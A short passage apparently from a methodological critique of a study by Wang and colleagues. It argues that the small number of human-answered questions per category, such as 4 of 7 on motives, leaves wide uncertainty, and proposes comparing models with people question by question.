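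The range is far wider within a single category. On motives, people answered 4 of 7 questions correctly, which is compatible with a true human score anywhere from 25 to 84 percent. Wang and colleagues could compare people and models more precisely, without recruiting anyone else, by reporting each model's score on the questions that people answered and comparing the results question by question.
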